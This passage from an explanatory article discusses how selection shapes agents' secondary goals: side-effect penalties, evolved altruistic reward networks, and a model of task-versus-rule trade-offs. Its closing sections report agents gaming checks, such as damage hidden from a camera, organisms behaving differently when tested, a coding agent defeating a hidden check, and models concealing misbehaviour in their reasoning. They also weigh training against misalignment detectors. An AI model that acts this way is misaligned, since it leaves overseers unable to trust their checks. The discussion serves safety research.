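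The results are sensitive to the settings. In a further experiment on the first task, AUP had just over half of the side effects instead of 28 percent. Training on more levels also tended to increase side effects, although AUP still had fewer than the unpenalised agent. With a penalty several times the usual strength, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tested most of their agents on the levels they had trained on, and counted only damage to green cells. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that even defining a general measure of side effects is difficult.

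Each of these agents learned alone. An engineer could use the penalised reward as fitness in a population, but fitness would then be another weighted sum, in which a large enough task reward could outweigh the AUP penalty.

### Selecting motives by the group's total

Group scoring can also change what agents try to achieve. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), agents from a population of 50 played two games in groups of five, scoring a point for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks them too quickly gets fewer overall.

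The agents learned by gradient descent, and population-based training adjusted their settings. Some also had a *reward network*, which calculated an extra reward from the points that all five players had recently earned. Depending on the network's weights, the other players' success could raise or lower an agent's reward. Only selection and mutation changed these weights.

In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which the program selected based on that agent's points. In the other, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which the program selected based on their combined points. The program still selected the rest of each agent based on that agent's own points.

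| Reward network | Choice of players | Combined points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Own | Random | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | Same as without a reward network |
| Own | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | About equally high |

A group in Harvest scores 400 if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. The shared networks did about as well as a hand-designed preference for equality from earlier research.

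A later paper, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), summarises the experiment as showing that altruistic motives evolved under group fitness but not under individual fitness. The fourth row of the table is an exception, because individual scoring also worked when cooperators met mostly other cooperators, but this required the program to measure how cooperative each agent was.

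Sharing a reward network makes cooperation easier, since no player can have more selfish motives than the rest of its group. The agents also knew exactly how many points the others had earned, so they couldn't deceive each other about their scores. The best motives differed between the games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find others' rewards pleasant, whereas Harvest seemed to need a more complicated preference.

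Researchers can also write such preferences by hand. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents with built-in altruism and fairness collected more reward in Cleanup than two kinds of comparison agent. The test used groups of two and only one random seed.

### When the environment rewards different goals at different times

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study how selection itself settles a conflict between two goals. For example, an assistant may have to choose between sending a document that a user wants (the task) and withholding it because of a rule (conduct).

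In the main example, the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in the other 20 percent, and the agents can't tell in advance which it will reward. All copies of an agent face the same situation. Each copy that made the rewarded choice leaves $m$ copies, and the others leave none.

If a share $f$ of a lineage does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ when the environment rewards the task and $m(1-f)$ when it rewards conduct. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

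$g(f)=\log m+0.8\log f+0.2\log(1-f)$

The slope is zero when $0.8/f = 0.2/(1-f)$, which gives $f$ = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore splits its copies 80 to 20, in the same proportions as the rewards. The table shows results for $m$ = 2 over ten generations, eight of which reward the task.

| Share doing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Size of the lineage after ten generations |
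|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 times the start |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 times |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 times |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct |

A copy in the 80–20 lineage succeeds 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less often than a copy that always does the task. But a lineage that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead, which happens on average in the fifth generation.

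This depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that all copies share the same state of the environment. If each copy faced its own independent 80–20 chance, failures would average out within the lineage, and always doing the task would be best. If the copies share a state in only half of the generations, doing the task 88 percent of the time is best.

The second assumption is that reproduction is all or nothing. The best share rises to 89 percent if copies that break a rule still produce a tenth of their usual offspring, and to 100 percent if they produce a fifth or more.

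Many selection programs for agents don't meet these assumptions because they average an agent's results over many tasks before deciding what to copy. If 80 percent of the tasks in one test reward completion and the agent can't tell which, always completing the task earns 80 percent and the mixture earns 68 percent, so the program would copy the task-only agent.

A lineage can grow fastest without behaving well. In the 80–20 lineage, agents do the task when the environment rewards conduct in 16 percent of all actions, compared with 20 percent in a task-only lineage. In another 16 percent, they refuse a task that the environment would have rewarded.

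### Fixed weights, learned trade-offs and prohibitions

Brennan and colleagues then compare three policies in a simulated environment with 144 situations. The situations vary in *task stakes* (how valuable the task is) and *conduct stakes* (how serious breaking the rule would be), each ranging from 0.25 to 3. When the conduct stakes are below 2, humans sometimes reward one choice and sometimes the other. In the remaining 60 situations, they never reward the task.

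The task-only policy lasts 1.6 generations on average. The fixed-weight policy does the task with probability

$f=\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-(2.18\,u_T-2.98\,u_C)}}$

where $u_T$ and $u_C$ are the task and conduct stakes, and 2.18 and 2.98 are the best weights for this environment. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, humans never reward the task. At task stakes of 1, the policy breaks the rule half a percent of the time. At 3, this rises to 29 percent, and at 6, beyond the stakes in the simulation, to more than 99 percent. A valuable enough task can buy any violation, as with the warehouse robots.

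The learned policy instead counts what humans have rewarded in each situation. If the situation has occurred $n$ times and humans rewarded the task $k$ times, the policy does the task with probability

$f=\dfrac{1+k}{2+n}$

Each situation occurs about 139 times in 20,000 generations. Where humans never rewarded the task, the learned policy ends up doing it in 1 of 141 cases, or 0.7 percent, regardless of the task's stakes. By then, its lineage falls behind the fastest possible growth by about 0.5 percent per generation, compared with 7 percent for the fixed weights. The learned policy needs about nine encounters with each situation to overtake the fixed weights. Even at the end of one simulated run, it broke the rule more often than the fixed weights did in 20 of the 60 situations.

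Brennan and colleagues call this learning *socialization*, and it can be undone. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times among humans, who never rewarded the task, and then moves to a test environment that always rewards it. Half of its copies break the rule after another 100 encounters. But if an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter, a first violation is more likely than not within 12 encounters. If the agent has had 1,000 encounters among humans, these numbers rise to 1,000 and 37. An agent that gradually forgets old experience loses its training within seven encounters in their example.

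An agent can't unlearn a hard prohibition, but the prohibition may be mistaken. The table compares such a prohibition with the learned policy and with a learner that starts with a strong belief in the rule, as if it had already seen humans reward conduct 10,000 times. Both columns cover 139 encounters with one situation. The first counts violations when an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter, and the second is for a group of 100 copies.

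| Policy | Violations if humans never reward the task | Chance of survival if humans reward the task 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 4.5 | 92% |
| Strongly convinced learner | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

A prohibition is therefore best when the designer is sure of the rule, or when the rule is probably right and a single violation would be disastrous. The low survival rates again depend on all-or-nothing reproduction. If agents that refuse a rewarded task still have some offspring, always refusing can be the best policy even when humans occasionally reward the task.

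### The small-network experiments

To see whether neural networks behave like the counting rule, Brennan and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 32 units in the same environment. Some learned to predict which choice humans would reward, while others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded choices. Some trained only on the latest observation, and others kept revisiting their whole history. The networks went through 20,000 generations with human rewards, then 3,000 generations (about 21 encounters per situation) in which the environment always rewarded the task.

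| Network | Training data | Behaviour after human rewards | Violations after task-only rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts rewards | Whole history | Close to the human trade-offs | 12% |
| Predicts rewards | Latest observation | Keeps drifting | Over 99% |
| Reinforcement | Whole history | Always the more often rewarded choice | About 0% |
| Reinforcement | Latest observation | Nearly always the more often rewarded choice | 100% |

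The violations are from situations where humans never rewarded the task. The learned policy reached 13 percent, and only the predicting network with its whole history resembled it. The reinforcement network with its whole history was poorly adapted by the model's standard, because a lineage that always makes the same choice eventually dies out. But it obeyed the absolute rules, which matter most, almost perfectly.

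The results were less reassuring when the task stakes were higher than in training. At twice the training maximum, the predicting networks broke an absolute rule 8 to 9 percent of the time, and the reinforcement networks 69 to 83 percent. Giving a predicting network an extra input that marked the forbidden situations raised its rate of violations to 43 percent.

These averages come from five runs with very small networks. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment with a language model but haven't run it.

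### When the check becomes part of the score

All these methods need a measure of the second goal, and once selection uses that measure, agents can exploit it like any other score. Suppose a mutant of robot A delivers 13 boxes and crushes 9, but only where the camera can't see, so its recorded damage is zero. It comes first under the weighted sum and the hard limit, and Pareto selection discards all the others. Group scoring still reflects the missing boxes, unless the robots also find a way to falsify the final count.

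Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently during a check, and one coding agent defeated a hallucination check even though the checking functions were hidden from it. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Brennan and colleagues assume accurate rewards in their own model, so it leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators.

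One response is to keep some checks out of selection and use them only at the end. The Alignment Forum essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10 percent of developers' ideas for training an AI produce one with the intended goals. A test passes 90 percent of these AIs and 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 AIs, the test would pass 9 with the intended goals and 9 without them, so an AI that passes has a 50 percent chance of having the intended goals.

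If the developers instead train each AI to pass the test, and passing is easy to learn, the bad ones will learn to pass too. An AI that passes then has only a 10 percent chance of being good. The essay therefore recommends running the test after training, discarding any AI that fails, and starting again with another idea.

This works because each attempt starts afresh, so a new AI inherits nothing that helped an earlier one pass. If a program checks a population every round and copies the survivors, the copies inherit whatever helped the survivors pass, and the 50 percent no longer holds. To keep the advantage of starting afresh, an engineer who finds a problem in the final population would have to discard the whole lineage, not just the agents that failed.

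### What it costs to hold a check back

In the example, only 18 percent of AIs pass, so the developers need between five and six training runs on average. Adding a second, equally accurate test that fails independently raises the chance that a passing AI is good to 90 percent, but it doubles the average number of runs to about 11. Repeated training and testing achieves little if the test is poor. If only 1 percent of AIs are good and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing AI has a 2 percent chance of being good.

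A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that developers may not be able to afford many discarded runs. It also objects that the attempts aren't independent, because the same community produced all the ideas. Suppose it is equally likely that none of the ideas work and that 20 percent of them do. The average is still 10 percent, and an AI that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being good. But if the first ten AIs fail and the eleventh passes, its chance of being good is only 19 percent, because the failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

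Keeping a check out of training also means giving up any improvement it could have produced. The reply uses Bayes' rule:

$\text{odds after passing} = \dfrac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\text{odds before the test}$

Training on a check usually makes the first factor smaller, but it may increase the second. In the example, the factors are 9 and 1/9, so the odds are even. If training on the check made it useless but raised the share of good AIs from 10 to 60 percent, developers would be better off training on it. This might happen if they used the check early, while the AI was still too weak to fake the result and its goals could still change. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, so we can conclude only that neither approach is always better.

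Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also says that training against detectors can be useful for studying how to prevent or remove bad motives, and that it is more useful the more robust the detector is. But if there are fewer alarms after such training, the AI may just have learned to avoid that detector. A second detector not used in training can help to check this, but only if the tricks that fool the first don't also fool the second.
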